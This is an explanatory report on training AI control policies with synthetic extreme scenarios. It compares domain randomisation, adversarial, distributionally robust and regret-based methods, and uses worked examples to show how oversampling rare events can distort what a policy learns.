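# Training AI on synthetic extreme scenarios beyond past experience: gains in robustness and distortions in what is learned

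## What it means to train on events that have not happened

A synthetic extreme scenario is an artificial situation that engineers build to train an AI system. It is either more severe than anything in the historical record or a severe combination of conditions that the record lacks. Each scenario specifies all the conditions the system faces, such as the road, traffic and weather for a self-driving car. Researchers build these scenarios for self-driving cars, robots, investment and infrastructure such as power grids.

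Developers use synthetic extreme scenarios because AI systems learn mostly from records of the past, which contain few disasters and no unprecedented ones. When the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a neural network that produces artificial camera and laser-scanner recordings, it said its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. Its examples of the network's output include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and an encounter with an elephant, and the company says the network lets it explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet". In this report, a generator is any simulator, statistical model or neural network that produces synthetic scenarios.

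### How a policy learns, and where it has nothing to go on

What the training shapes is a policy, the learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out two ways of getting one. In reinforcement learning the system tries actions, receives a reward for good ones and a penalty for bad ones, and shifts towards whatever earns more. In imitation learning it copies an expert. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, takes M recorded pairs of a situation s and the expert's action a, and looks for the policy settings θ that minimise

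(1/M) Σ ℓ(a, f(s, θ))

where f is the policy's output and ℓ is a penalty that grows as that output departs from what the expert did. Every term in the sum is a situation that somebody recorded. A situation that occurs once in a million pairs carries a millionth of the weight, and one that never occurs carries none, so the training puts no direct pressure on how the policy behaves there.

Small mistakes make this worse. Santana explains that a slightly wrong action takes the learner into a state the expert rarely visited, where its predictions are less certain and further errors compound the first. Recordings of good drivers contain few examples of a car already sliding, which is the kind of state where an emergency tends to start.

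Reinforcement learning does not depend on an expert, but it still depends on experience, since a policy earns rewards only in the situations its trainers put it in, and those are seldom real emergencies. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that real attempts use up time, equipment, energy and supervision, and that a failure may damage something. Much of the practice therefore happens in simulation, and somebody has to decide what the simulation contains. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) makes this decision explicit by treating the training distribution, meaning how often each scenario occurs in training, as something to optimise in its own right. It describes replaying ordinary traffic, working through a graded curriculum and adversarial training (training against scenarios chosen because the current policy does badly on them) as differing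 mainly in how they construct that distribution.

How unreliable a model is outside its training data depends on the problem. In *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling*, Nzoyem (2026) trained an ordinary neural network on part of a rising cosine wave and tested it on stretches it had never seen. The mean squared error was about 0.0002 inside the training range and 2.37 outside it. He then trained the same kind of network to predict one air-quality sensor from another, using the lower readings for training and the higher ones for testing, and the error fell from 0.32 inside the training range to 0.23 outside it. Both are toy problems with a single input, far simpler than driving, but they show that a model can do well beyond its data if the pattern happens to continue. It is impossible to tell from the training data alone whether it will. Nzoyem adds that networks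 in this position often make unrealistic predictions with high confidence, so users can't rely on low confidence to warn them of errors.

Evidence from operational weather forecasting is also mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports that earlier evaluations found AI models fell well short on record-breaking weather and severe tropical cyclones, which raised the concern that their success depends on conditions well represented in training. The paper evaluated three leading models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the operational AI models improved cyclone forecasts in several respects. Cyclones are rare, but most are not unprecedented, so this result is better evidence of how models perform when training examples are scarce than when there are none.

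### Old dangers at new rates, and new dangers

Scarce data and absent data are different problems, but both fall under distribution shift, which is any difference between how often each scenario occurs in the training data and how often it occurs when the system is in use.

The support of a distribution is the set of scenarios to which it gives more than zero probability. Suppose a driver learned in a town where the roads freeze two days a year and moves to one where they freeze for two months. She already knows ice, and only its frequency has changed. But if the new town also floods and she has never seen a road under water, the flood lies outside the support of her experience.

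The difference matters because the standard repair works only for the ice. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, analyse a method that multiplies each training example by

w = (its probability in deployment) / (its probability in training).

If ice makes up 1% of training and 10% of deployment, reweighting counts each icy example ten times. The flood's share of training is zero, so its weight would require dividing by zero, and there is no flooded example to apply it to. Fang and colleagues prove that when every case possible in deployment is also possible in training, the reweighted training loss equals the true expected loss for every possible model. Otherwise, if the loss on every example is above zero, the reweighted loss is strictly below the true loss for every model. The training score looks better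 than it should because it leaves out the floods. Their fix is to add a few real examples from the missing region to the training set. Nobody has such examples of an event that has never happened, and invented scenarios are meant to supply them.

Two cautions apply to this distinction. First, researchers use "unseen" quite loosely. *WILDS* (2020), a widely known benchmark, separates changes in the proportions of familiar domains from tests on domains absent from training, but its absent domains are things like a different hospital or wildlife camera, typically similar to those in the training set. A good score there is weak evidence about catastrophes. Second, sixty years of records may lack a storm that the climate could have produced at any time. Such a storm is within the support of the real process but missing from the sample. This makes little difference to the policy, which has no example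 to learn from whether the storm is inside the support or outside it.

### Three things people call synthetic data

Much synthetic data has nothing to do with disasters. *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, notes that work on synthetic data has traditionally centred on privacy. An organisation that cannot share its customers' records can share artificial ones with similar statistics. A generator built for this purpose works well if its output resembles ordinary data.

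Gu and colleagues focus mainly on producing extra examples of rare events that have already happened, such as market crashes and extreme rainfall, so that a model has enough of them to learn from. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) is an example from driving. It reconstructs ordinary recorded drives as photorealistic scenes and turns them into dangerous encounters paired with a manoeuvre that avoids the collision. Near-collisions are scarce in the recordings, but they are not unprecedented.

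Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, use "gray swan" for an extreme event that is plausible and foreseeable but has not yet occurred, unlike a "black swan", which nobody knows of until it arrives. They started from the real state of the atmosphere in September 2022, when Hurricane Fiona was heading north over the Atlantic. Using a partly learned weather model, they searched for small changes to that state that would make the storm turn into the east coast of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The resulting storm had a central pressure of 919 hectopascals, compared with 940 for Sandy (lower is more intense).

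Only this last kind of data involves training on events that have not happened. Experiments with known rare events are still relevant to it when the same mechanism applies. For example, a policy that encounters crashes far too often in training may become overly cautious whether or not those crashes copy real ones.

Hakim and Agrawal list synthetic training data among the uses of their storms, along with emergency planning, infrastructure design and insurance. They also concede that the method gives no information about how probable the storms are. Emergency planners can still use the storms, because they can plan a response to one without knowing its probability. Using them to train a model is harder, because someone has to decide how many to include in the training set, and under ordinary training that number serves as an estimate of how common such storms are.

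### Planning, stress testing and deployment need different distributions

*Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026), a tutorial for operations researchers, is built on this point. Historical data supply a distribution called the nominal distribution, P. The decision depends on another distribution, Q, and working out what Q should be is often the hard part. The tutorial's simplest example is a shop ordering stock. If an unsold unit costs h and a missed sale costs b, the best order is the b/(b+h) quantile of demand. With h at 1 and b at 4, the shop should order enough to cover demand 80% of the time. That quantile has to come from the coming season's demand, so a shop that calculates it from last year's sales will order too little if demand has risen.

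Planning requires a distribution Q that covers the likely range of conditions in realistic proportions. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with power cuts in ten counties around Atlanta, training a generator on 245,472 snapshots from 2018 to 2024. A utility deciding where to station repair crews needs to know which counties tend to lose power together, so the researchers check whether the generator reproduces each county's past range of outages and the past correlations between counties. The example does not go beyond the historical record.

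A stress distribution is instead meant to expose weaknesses, so it is deliberately skewed towards bad outcomes. Cheng and colleagues apply one to a portfolio of six funds. An adversary shifts each simulated daily return in the direction that hurts the portfolio most, subject to a penalty that rises with the square of the shift, and the portfolio is then optimised again on the shifted returns. A larger value of the setting γ weakens the penalty and so allows larger shifts. Of the four values they tried, from 0.01 to 10, the second mildest (0.1) did best on later market data, so results did not steadily improve with severity. Their separate stress check is too gentle to add much. It lowers every fund's daily return by a tenth of a percentage point, and since each portfolio is fully invested, every portfolio loses the same amount each day. They describe the check as a simple diagnostic.

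A model deployed in changed conditions, such as a new region or market regime, needs a third kind of distribution, corrected to describe how often events will occur there. Problems arise when one kind of distribution is used in place of another. A stress distribution is a poor forecast, and a policy trained on it as though it were one will behave as if disaster were always near. A generator can therefore be good for one purpose and bad for another, which is why Cheng and colleagues want each generator judged by the decisions it leads to. They add that simpler statistical methods are sometimes just as effective.

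### Testing a policy and training it

Engineers can also use an extreme scenario only to test a finished policy. They run the policy through the scenario and record what happens without changing it, whereas training changes the policy in response to the outcome. If the scenario is unrealistic, a test gives a misleading result that an engineer can investigate and discard, but training builds the mistake into the system's behaviour, where it is much harder to find.

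Simulated scenarios can be used to train a system or to test it, and the two uses are easily confused. Waymo describes the same simulations as preparing its driving software for rare events and as creating "a more rigorous safety benchmark". Gao and colleagues treat simulation as a source of experience in one chapter and as a means of evaluation in another, and experiments support this separation. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), driving policies tended to do best on adversarial scenarios from the generator used to train them. Performance on scenarios from other sources fell more for policies trained on a more fixed set of attacks. If a company trains and tests its software with the same generator, the score is therefore likely to overstate how well the software handles other scenarios.

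The type of test also affects the measured benefit. An open-loop test compares a planner's proposed path with a reference path, while in a closed-loop test the planner drives and its choices affect what happens next. Theocharous and colleagues found that their synthetic encounters improved planning in critical scenarios for two planners, but that the benefit in closed-loop driving differed between them.

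### Where opinion divides

Advocates of training on invented extremes argue that a policy trained on imperfect simulated disasters will handle a real one better than a policy trained on none. Some use adversarial training, and others use domain randomisation, which means training across many randomly drawn simulator settings in the hope that reality falls within their range.

Sceptics reply that the policy also learns any errors the generator makes about how often a disaster happens, what it looks like or what an action does during it. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) argues that unconstrained worst-case training can make a driving policy excessively cautious instead of teaching it to avoid accidents.

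A third group thinks invented extremes help only when something ties them to reality. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) would let a car practise on ice as often as its trainers like, provided its decisions remain optimal for the real frequency of icy roads. *RCG* (2025) takes the structure of its scenarios from real crashes, on the grounds that some earlier generators were optimized so heavily for collisions that the other vehicles no longer behaved like real traffic.

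Much of this dispute is about facts. Can a generator produce credible events worse than any in its data? Does practice on them carry over to real emergencies? Does the policy learn the danger, or the simulation's errors? *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) likewise examines whether its scenarios are plausible, whether the resulting robustness extends to other attacks, and whether the gains transfer to rare events in the real world. All of its experiments, including those on real-world transfer, were run in a simulator using scenarios converted from recorded traffic.

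## The case for training beyond the record

Suppose a flood of a given size has a 1 in 500 chance of occurring in any year. There is about an 89% chance that sixty years of measurements contain no such flood, so an engineer training a dam controller on them will probably have no example to use. Another sixty years of measurements would lower that chance only to 79%. A longer record does not help at all when the danger comes from something new, such as a type of load nobody has connected to the grid before. Advocates of synthetic scenarios conclude that collecting more measurements solves the problem slowly and only in part.

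Engineers also can't easily collect the missing events in the real world. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) argued in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that the cost and danger of real-world training lead developers to confine it to a few conditions, and the policy then fails when something like friction changes. Jiang (2023) criticised simulators with a fixed set of worlds on similar grounds in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*. The learner masters those worlds and stops improving, while the real world keeps producing situations outside them. Listing the dangerous cases by hand doesn't solve this either. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) argued in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that a correct list of edge cases may be impossible to produce, and they traced many of the risks of AI to systems acting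 unexpectedly in situations their designers had not considered.

A policy still acts in situations its training data did not cover. A braking controller trained only on dry asphalt will apply some pressure on ice, in an amount extrapolated from asphalt. Advocates of synthetic training compare an imperfect simulation of ice with that extrapolation, rather than with a perfect simulation. Their case is strongest where engineers know the laws that govern a danger and lack only recorded examples of it. For instance, a simulator can use tyre physics to compute a skid that no car in the fleet has had. The case is weaker for market panics, because nobody has equally good equations for them.

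Developers who train on invented scenarios must still decide which ones to invent and how much weight to give each. Dennis and colleagues connect this to what decision theorists call decisions under ignorance, where someone can list what might happen but not how likely each possibility is. Laplace treated all the possibilities as equally likely, which corresponds to domain randomisation. Abraham Wald proposed preparing for the worst one, as adversarial training does. Leonard Savage proposed minimising the largest regret, and Dennis and colleagues based their method on his rule. A fourth approach, distributionally robust optimisation, starts from the recorded data and allows for them to be wrong by up to a set amount.

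In the formulas below, U(π, ω) is the total reward that policy π earns in scenario ω, and Ω is the set of scenarios the designer allows.

### Domain randomisation

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation*, trained a neural network only on simulated images to locate real objects on a table from one camera image. Their simulator's images were crude, and they varied almost everything in them at random instead of making them realistic. They gave the table, floor, robot and objects random textures (flat colours, gradients and chequer patterns), changed the number and position of the lights and the camera's position and angle, and added up to ten irrelevant objects to the table. They reasoned that with enough variety the real world "may appear to the model as just another variation". The network located real objects to within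 about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation.

For a policy, the objective is the average reward over the random draws:

maximise over π: E[U(π, ω)], with ω drawn at random from Ω

Engineers build a simulator and calibrate it to the real machine as closely as they can. They then choose a range for each uncertain quantity, such as mass, friction or sensor noise. At the start of each practice run, the simulator draws a new value from each range. The policy acts under those conditions, and training shifts the policy towards actions that bring higher average reward. In the simplest version, they then deploy the policy without further training on real data.

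Why should this work on a scene the network has never met? *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives the reasoning in a formula. An image o(x, e) depends on something relevant to the task, x, such as an object's position, and something irrelevant, e, such as its texture. Training minimises the average loss over both:

E over e, E over x: ℓ(o(x, e), y)

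The right answer doesn't depend on features such as texture, which vary across the training scenes. A network that relies on texture makes errors whenever the texture changes, so training pushes it to ignore texture. A real table then differs from the training scenes only in features that the network has been trained to ignore.

That argument covers changes in appearance, but emergencies also change which action is right. A driver can ignore the colour of the road but has to adjust for ice. When training randomises friction, a policy without memory can at best find a compromise that works tolerably across the range. A policy with memory can do better because it can infer how slippery the road is from how the car responded to the last touch of the brake. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that several well-known projects used recurrent networks, which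 carry information forward from one moment to the next, and that the resulting policies adapted well.

*AgentRobustBench* (2026) extends the same approach to AI software agents that call external tools. It replaces sensor noise with noisy text, and mechanical faults with temporary failures of the services the agents call.

Domain randomisation aims for the best average score over a range of scenarios, but a policy with a high average can still fail badly in some of them. Dennis and colleagues construct a game in which five policies each average 80 points across the possible scenarios but can fail in some, while a sixth scores 75 and succeeds in all of them. Maximising the average selects one of the five, and reweighting the scenarios doesn't help, because under any set of weights at least one of the five averages 80 or more.

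Random sampling is also likely to miss rare combinations of conditions. If a scenario has ten independent conditions and each is severe in a tenth of draws, all ten are severe together once in ten billion draws on average. Jiang makes the general point that the larger the space of scenarios, the less likely random sampling is to hit the particular ones worth learning from.

Recent theory deals more with finding the policy that performs best on average than with how that policy will perform in reality. Much of this work is on the linear-quadratic regulator, a textbook control problem in which the system responds in proportion to the control and the penalty grows with the square of the error. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses when step-by-step improvement converges on the controller with the best average performance. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient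 Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) shows how drawing new parameters in every episode helps to compute that controller efficiently. Older robust-control methods instead fixed a set of scenarios at the outset.

Both papers concern performance across the simulated range, not the performance lost in moving to the real system. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) reports that every bound on that loss known to its authors assumes at least a finite set of actions. Steering and braking vary continuously, so those bounds do not directly cover an ordinary car.

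### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the average with the worst case:

maximise over π: the minimum over ω in Ω of U(π, ω)

Pinto and colleagues thought it infeasible to list every way a simulator might differ from reality, so they treated any such difference as an extra force. A floor with more friction than the simulated one behaves like the simulated floor plus a push against the foot. An opponent that can push the robot can therefore imitate many modelling errors without anyone having to list them.

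The robot and an opponent train in alternation. First the opponent's policy stays fixed while the robot learns to cope with its pushes. Then the robot's policy stays fixed while the opponent learns, and the opponent is rewarded by the amount the robot loses. The cycle repeats until both policies settle. The opponent has to keep learning because a robot trained against a fixed opponent could learn to handle that opponent's pushes and little else. On a simulated one-legged hopper, the opponent learned to push the foot sideways when it was in the air, and to counteract gravity and reduce the foot's grip when it was on the ground.

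The designer also has to limit the opponent's strength. The method is just ordinary reinforcement learning if the opponent can't apply any force, but the robot can never do its task and learns nothing if the opponent can apply too much. Between these extremes, a stronger opponent makes training focus on worse outcomes.

Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five simulated bodies, training fifty policies per task. When they changed the torso's mass or the friction after training, the policies trained against an opponent usually kept more of their reward. The method did not always reduce performance in undisturbed conditions. The best two-legged walker scored 5,854, against 5,418 for ordinary training, and the best hoppers were nearly level, at 3,590 and 3,614. All these tests took place in the simulator and changed only a couple of physical constants, so the conditions were much less extreme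 than a disaster.

*Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines catastrophic events in a car-racing simulator. A risk-averse driver trained against a learned opponent had substantially fewer of these events than drivers trained without an opponent. The learned opponent's disturbances were also stronger than random ones.

The worst-case objective is attractive because its guarantee requires no probabilities. If the best achievable minimum is V, a policy that attains it earns at least V in every scenario in Ω, however rare. This is more useful than a good average for an event that has never happened and whose probability nobody can estimate. But training has to find the worst case. Pinto and colleagues approximate the solution because solving the game exactly takes too much computation. An opponent that learns badly can miss a dangerous scenario and make the policy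 look safer than it is.

Work on planning suggests that the search may not need to cover very much. *Learning Scenario Reduction for Two-Stage Robust Optimization with Discrete Uncertainty* (2026) studies problems such as choosing where to build facilities before demand is known. The planner commits to a decision x, the worst scenario ξ on a finite list occurs, and the planner makes the best response y still available:

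minimise over x: c·x + max over ξ of (min over y of the cost of responding)

The paper's method builds a shorter list by repeatedly adding the scenario that raises the worst-case cost the most. Between 2% and 8% of the scenarios were enough to come within 1% of the worst-case cost for the full list. If training behaves similarly, a few well-chosen emergencies could give most of the benefit of a very large collection. But the planner draws up the full list, perhaps from historical cases, and the paper treats it as complete, so a disaster missing from it has no effect on the plan.

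### Distributionally robust optimisation

Worst-case training counts every scenario in Ω equally, whether it lies just beyond past experience or far outside it. Distributionally robust optimisation uses the record to tell these apart. It starts from the empirical distribution P̂, which gives each of the recorded observations the same probability, and prepares for the worst distribution Q within a set distance ρ:

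maximise over π: the minimum, over all Q with W(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ, of the expected U(π, ω) under Q

W is the Wasserstein distance. Moving an amount of probability p over a distance d counts as p × d, and W is the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. The radius ρ therefore limits how much the record can be rearranged.

Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson (2026), in *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making*, apply this idea to constraints, requiring each one to hold with probability at least 1 − ε under every distribution within the radius. They illustrate it with a problem that has one observed number, v, and one decision, x. Choosing x = 1 is profitable, but the constraint v + x ≤ 2 permits it only when v is at most 1. The ten recorded values of v run from 0 to 1, with the top three at 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, so x = 1 was the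 right choice every time. The policy is a straight line in v, and it chooses 1 wherever the line is above 0.5. A method that copies the correct decisions learns a flat line at 1, so it always chooses 1. A second method also checks the constraint on every recorded value, but it learns the same policy because x = 1 satisfies the constraint at all of them. Pourahmadi and colleagues tested both policies on ten higher values, four of which were above 1 (1.02, 1.08, 1.15 and 1.25). Both policies chose 1 every time, so each broke the constraint four times.

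Some arithmetic shows why the robust method behaves differently. Each observation carries a tenth of the probability. Pushing the one at 1.00 just past the limit costs almost nothing. The one at 0.95 costs 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and the one at 0.90 costs 0.010. A budget slightly above 0.015 is therefore enough to put 30% of the probability beyond the limit. If the designer tolerates a 20% chance of violation, always choosing 1 is no longer acceptable. The learned line has to slope downwards and cross 0.5 before v reaches 1, and the policy gives up some profitable decisions near the limit in return. (Pourahmadi and colleagues also let the worst case alter the decisions attached to the observations, which makes their version more cautious than this calculation.)

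The protection comes from near misses in the record. If the highest recorded value had been 0.50, the same budget could have moved only 3% of the probability past the limit, and always choosing 1 would have passed the test. The protection also depends on the written constraint to locate the limit, because the data contain no violations. This is the favourable case described earlier, in which engineers know the rule that makes an event dangerous but have never recorded one.

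Pourahmadi and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated power grid with three generators. The most expensive generator is needed only when demand passes a threshold, which happened during a few peak hours in the training data. The costs below are totals over thirty simulated days and include a $1,000 penalty for each unit of unmet demand.

| Training method | Demand as in training | Higher demand |
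|---|---|---|
| Copy the optimal schedules | $5,093 | $11,023 |
| Minimise cost and enforce constraints on the training data | $5,683 | $9,201 |
| Distributionally robust | $6,709 | $8,726 |

Under the higher load, the robust policy left 0.59 units of demand unmet, compared with 4.85 for copying, but it cost 32% more when nothing had changed. On these figures, high demand would have to occur about 41% of the time before the robust policy was cheaper on average than copying, and about 68% of the time before it was cheaper than the policy in the middle row. The robust policy therefore looks uneconomical for rare events at this cost of unmet demand. If each unit of unmet demand cost ten times as much and the schedules stayed the same, the 68% threshold would fall to about 7%, so the economic case for preparing is much stronger for disasters than for minor shortages.

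The formal guarantee is conditional. The constraints hold with the chosen probability if the true distribution lies within ρ of the record.

### Regret-based scenario design

An opponent rewarded for a policy's failure can easily win by making the task impossible. In the maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues, a worst-case opponent can wall off the goal. Every policy then scores the same, so the learner gains nothing.

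Considering only the worst outcome can also lead to absurd choices. In another of their games, policy A scores 0 in both of two scenarios, while policy B scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. The worst-case rule prefers A, because 0 is better than −1. Regret measures something else, the shortfall from the best that any policy could have achieved in the same scenario:

Regret(π, ω) = (max over π′ of U(π′, ω)) − U(π, ω)

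A's largest regret is 100 and B's is 1, so a designer who minimises the largest regret chooses B.

Nobody knows the best achievable score in a newly invented scenario, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second learner. In their method, PAIRED, a third learning agent, the scenario designer, places the start, goal and obstacles in a maze. Both learners attempt the maze several times, and the estimated regret is the second learner's best score minus the main learner's average. Training rewards the main learner for reducing this number and the other two agents for increasing it. An impossible maze gives both learners the same score, so the designer gets no reward. If the learners also get a bonus for finishing quickly, the designer gets the most reward for the easiest maze that the second learner solves and the main learner doesn't, so it has to build harder mazes as the main learner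 improves.

The researchers then tested the learners on human-designed mazes that none of them had seen. PAIRED's learners solved 40% of attempts at a maze called Labyrinth and 18% at one called Maze. Learners trained against a worst-case opponent solved 10% and 0%, and those trained on random layouts solved neither. On easier layouts that differed from training mainly in the number of obstacles, learners from all three methods generally coped. Choosing scenarios well therefore made the most difference on the least familiar tests, though these are small grid worlds and PAIRED's learners still failed most attempts at both Labyrinth and Maze.

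Dennis and colleagues prove a result that suits emergencies well. It assumes that every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, with a larger gap in reward between the two groups than within either, and that some single policy succeeds in every scenario where success is possible. Under these assumptions, any policy that minimises the largest regret also succeeds in all those scenarios. Such a driving policy would avoid every crash in Ω that any driver could have avoided. The second assumption is demanding. If two emergencies look identical at first but need opposite reactions, no single policy can handle both, and the result does not apply.

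They also prove that the main learner ends up with a minimum-regret policy if the three agents reach an equilibrium in which the scenario designer and the second learner jointly do the best they can against it. Training may never reach that equilibrium. Jiang reports that in a car-racing simulator, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to favour the second learner, so the estimated regret was high even though the main learner could learn little from them. Generating tracks at random and keeping the most challenging produced tracks more like real racing circuits.

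### When reality lies outside the set

All these guarantees require the real event to lie inside the set that the training covered, whether that is the scenarios in Ω or the distributions within ρ of the record. One might hope that a near miss would be good enough. *SPiDR* (2025), a paper on safe transfer from simulation, shows that for domain randomisation it sometimes isn't. In its counterexample a safety limit d caps the expected harm that a policy may cause. One action earns the most reward, and training selects it whatever mixture of simulators the designer uses. In the real system that action causes expected harm of

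(1/2 + 2ε) × γ / (1 − γ)

where γ discounts later harm and ε is a small number that governs the mismatch with the simulators. This exceeds d even though every simulator can be arbitrarily close to reality. The limit is so near the harm expected in simulation that a tiny mismatch is enough to cross it. Only the other action is safe, and plain domain randomisation cannot learn to choose it.

Fitting the random ranges to data from the real system before training can make them more likely to cover reality. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) examines whether the fitted distribution approaches the true dynamics as the data grow, and how far it narrows the gap between simulation and reality compared with uniform ranges. The drawback for unprecedented events is that the fitted ranges concentrate on what the data make plausible, and the data come from a record that contains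 no such events.

A policy can also do well in conditions its guarantee doesn't cover. Pourahmadi and colleagues trained policies to assign 40 employees to 20 shifts, using forecasts of between 25% and 55% of peak demand, and tested them on forecasts of between 65% and 90%. The average distance between training and test forecasts was 0.376 and the robust policy's radius was 0.011, so the surge was far outside the guarantee. The robust policy still cost $6,686 per scenario, compared with $14,018 for the policy that only enforced constraints on the training data and $28,457 for the one that copied optimal schedules. It had learned to assign more people across all shifts, which happened to suit a surge. Scheduling with perfect foresight would have cost $1,685, so the policy was still severely understaffed.

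The same experiment supports the claim that more ordinary data are no substitute for preparation. The constraint-enforcing policy cost $9,641 in the surge after training on 500 scenarios, while the robust policy cost $7,650 after training on only 50. The researchers chose the radius using validation data with ordinary demand. However, the candidate values were fixed fractions of the measured distance to the surge, which an engineer preparing for something that has never happened would not know.

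## The case against: how invented extremes distort what is learned

Sceptics judge synthetic training by how a car drives all year, because the same policy controls it in every kind of weather. Advocates consider only the icy days when they compare a rough simulation of ice with a guess extrapolated from dry asphalt. If practice on invented disasters makes the car drive slightly worse in ordinary weather, its passengers are worse off on nearly every trip and benefit only if such a disaster happens.

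Critics also object that nobody can check what a model learns from invented events. Training moves a policy towards whatever earns reward in its data, and does so just as effectively when the data are false. An engineer who simulates rain can compare the simulation with real recordings set aside for the purpose. No such recordings exist for an event that has never happened, and even its probability is largely guesswork. Sixty years without a flood of a given size rule out annual probabilities above about 5% at the usual 95% confidence, because a flood with a 5% annual probability would appear in about 95% of such records. But the same sixty years barely help to distinguish an annual probability of 1 in 200 from one of 1 in 20,000. The engineer must still choose how many floods to put in the training set, and if that number is badly wrong, the mistake may stay hidden until a real flood arrives.

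### Three kinds of error

Let e be the event (ice or no ice), o what the system observes, a its action and r the result. For a single decision, a simulator amounts to three probabilities multiplied together:

P(e) × P(o | e) × P(r | e, a)

P(e) is how often the event occurs. P(o | e) is how likely each observation is when it does, and P(r | e, a) is how likely each result is if the system takes action a during the event.

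Synthetic data contain a frequency error if an extreme event occurs in them more or less often than it really happens. They contain an appearance error if the event's observable signs are wrong, for example if ice always glitters when real ice is often invisible. They contain a consequence error if an action taken during the event has the wrong result, for example if a simulated car stops on ice in half the distance a real one needs.

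After observing o, the best action is the one with the highest expected reward,

Σ over e: P(e | o) × R(e, a)

where R(e, a) is the average reward for action a during e, and P(e | o) is proportional to P(e) × P(o | e). All three errors can therefore change the decision. Engineers can sometimes check appearance and consequence piece by piece, for instance by measuring a tyre's grip on a frozen test track. No test track reveals how often an unprecedented event will happen, so the sceptics' case is clearest for frequency.

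### The icy road

Jiang and colleagues illustrate frequency error with ice that a driver can hardly see in advance. Trainers have good reason to show a car more ice than it will meet, since it needs the practice, but the car may then drive slowly in fair weather too. Some invented numbers show when that happens. Suppose each trip earns the following reward:

| | Clear road | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 10 | −90 |
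| Slow | 7 | 5 |

A warning light comes on in 90% of icy trips and 5% of clear ones. The simulator reproduces both rates correctly, and only the share of icy trips in training is in question.

Slowing down is worse by 3 on a clear road and better by 95 on ice. It is better on average when 95 × P(ice) is greater than 3 × P(clear), or when the chance of ice is above 3/98 (about 3.1%).

Now take 10,000 real trips with ice on 1% of them. The light comes on in 90 of the 100 icy trips and in 495 of the 9,900 clear ones. When it is on, the chance of ice is 90/585, or 15%. When it is off, the chance is 10/9,415, or 0.1%. The best policy is therefore to slow down only on a warning, even though 85% of warnings are false. Its average reward is

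- on a clear road: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 7 = 9.85
- on ice: 0.90 × 5 + 0.10 × (−90) = −4.50
- overall: 0.99 × 9.85 + 0.01 × (−4.50) = 9.71

Suppose instead that 30% of the training trips are icy. Out of 10,000 trips, the light stays off in 300 icy ones and 6,650 clear ones, so the chance of ice when the light is off is 300/6,950, or 4.3%. That is above 3.1%, so the policy learns to slow down whether the light is on or not. On real roads it earns 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 5 = 6.98, which is 28% less than it could have earned.

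With the light off, the odds of ice are the training odds multiplied by 0.10/0.95, and slowing is the better choice once the resulting odds exceed 3/95. This happens when the training odds reach 0.30, or about 23% ice. With the light on, the multiplier is 0.90/0.05, which gives a lower limit of about 0.18% ice. Below that limit, the policy ignores the warning and never slows down, as does a policy that never saw ice in training.

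| Ice in training | What the policy learns | Reward at 1% real ice | Reward at 10% real ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never slow down | 9.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.18% to 23% | Slow down on a warning | 9.71 | 8.42 |
| Above 23% | Always slow down | 6.98 | 6.80 |

If ice occurs 1% of the time in reality, a trainer could make it twenty times as common in training without hurting the policy's performance. Moderate oversampling can be harmless because a policy chooses between actions, and a distorted probability does no damage until it changes that choice. At the same 1% rate, heavy oversampling is worse than training with no ice at all. The order reverses if ice is common. At 10%, the policy trained with heavy oversampling, which always slows down, earns 6.80, while the policy trained without ice earns nothing. The two earn the same at 3.1%.

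The width of the harmless range depends on how well the policy can recognise the danger and how bad the danger is. If the light caught 99% of icy trips, the policy would not switch to permanent caution until 75% of training trips were icy. With no light, it would switch at 3.1%. Making the crash ten times worse, at −900, also lowers the switching point to about 3.1%, even with the original light. The margin for error is therefore smallest for dangers that are both hard to detect and catastrophic, which are the ones that make people want synthetic scenarios. A simulator that exaggerates the damage from a crash also has much the same effect as one that exaggerates how often crashes happen.

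Jiang and colleagues state that changing how often scenarios appear in training leaves the best decision unchanged if the observations so far identify which scenario the policy is in and training covers every scenario that can really occur. A perfect warning light would meet the first condition. The second fails when an unprecedented event occurs that nobody simulated.

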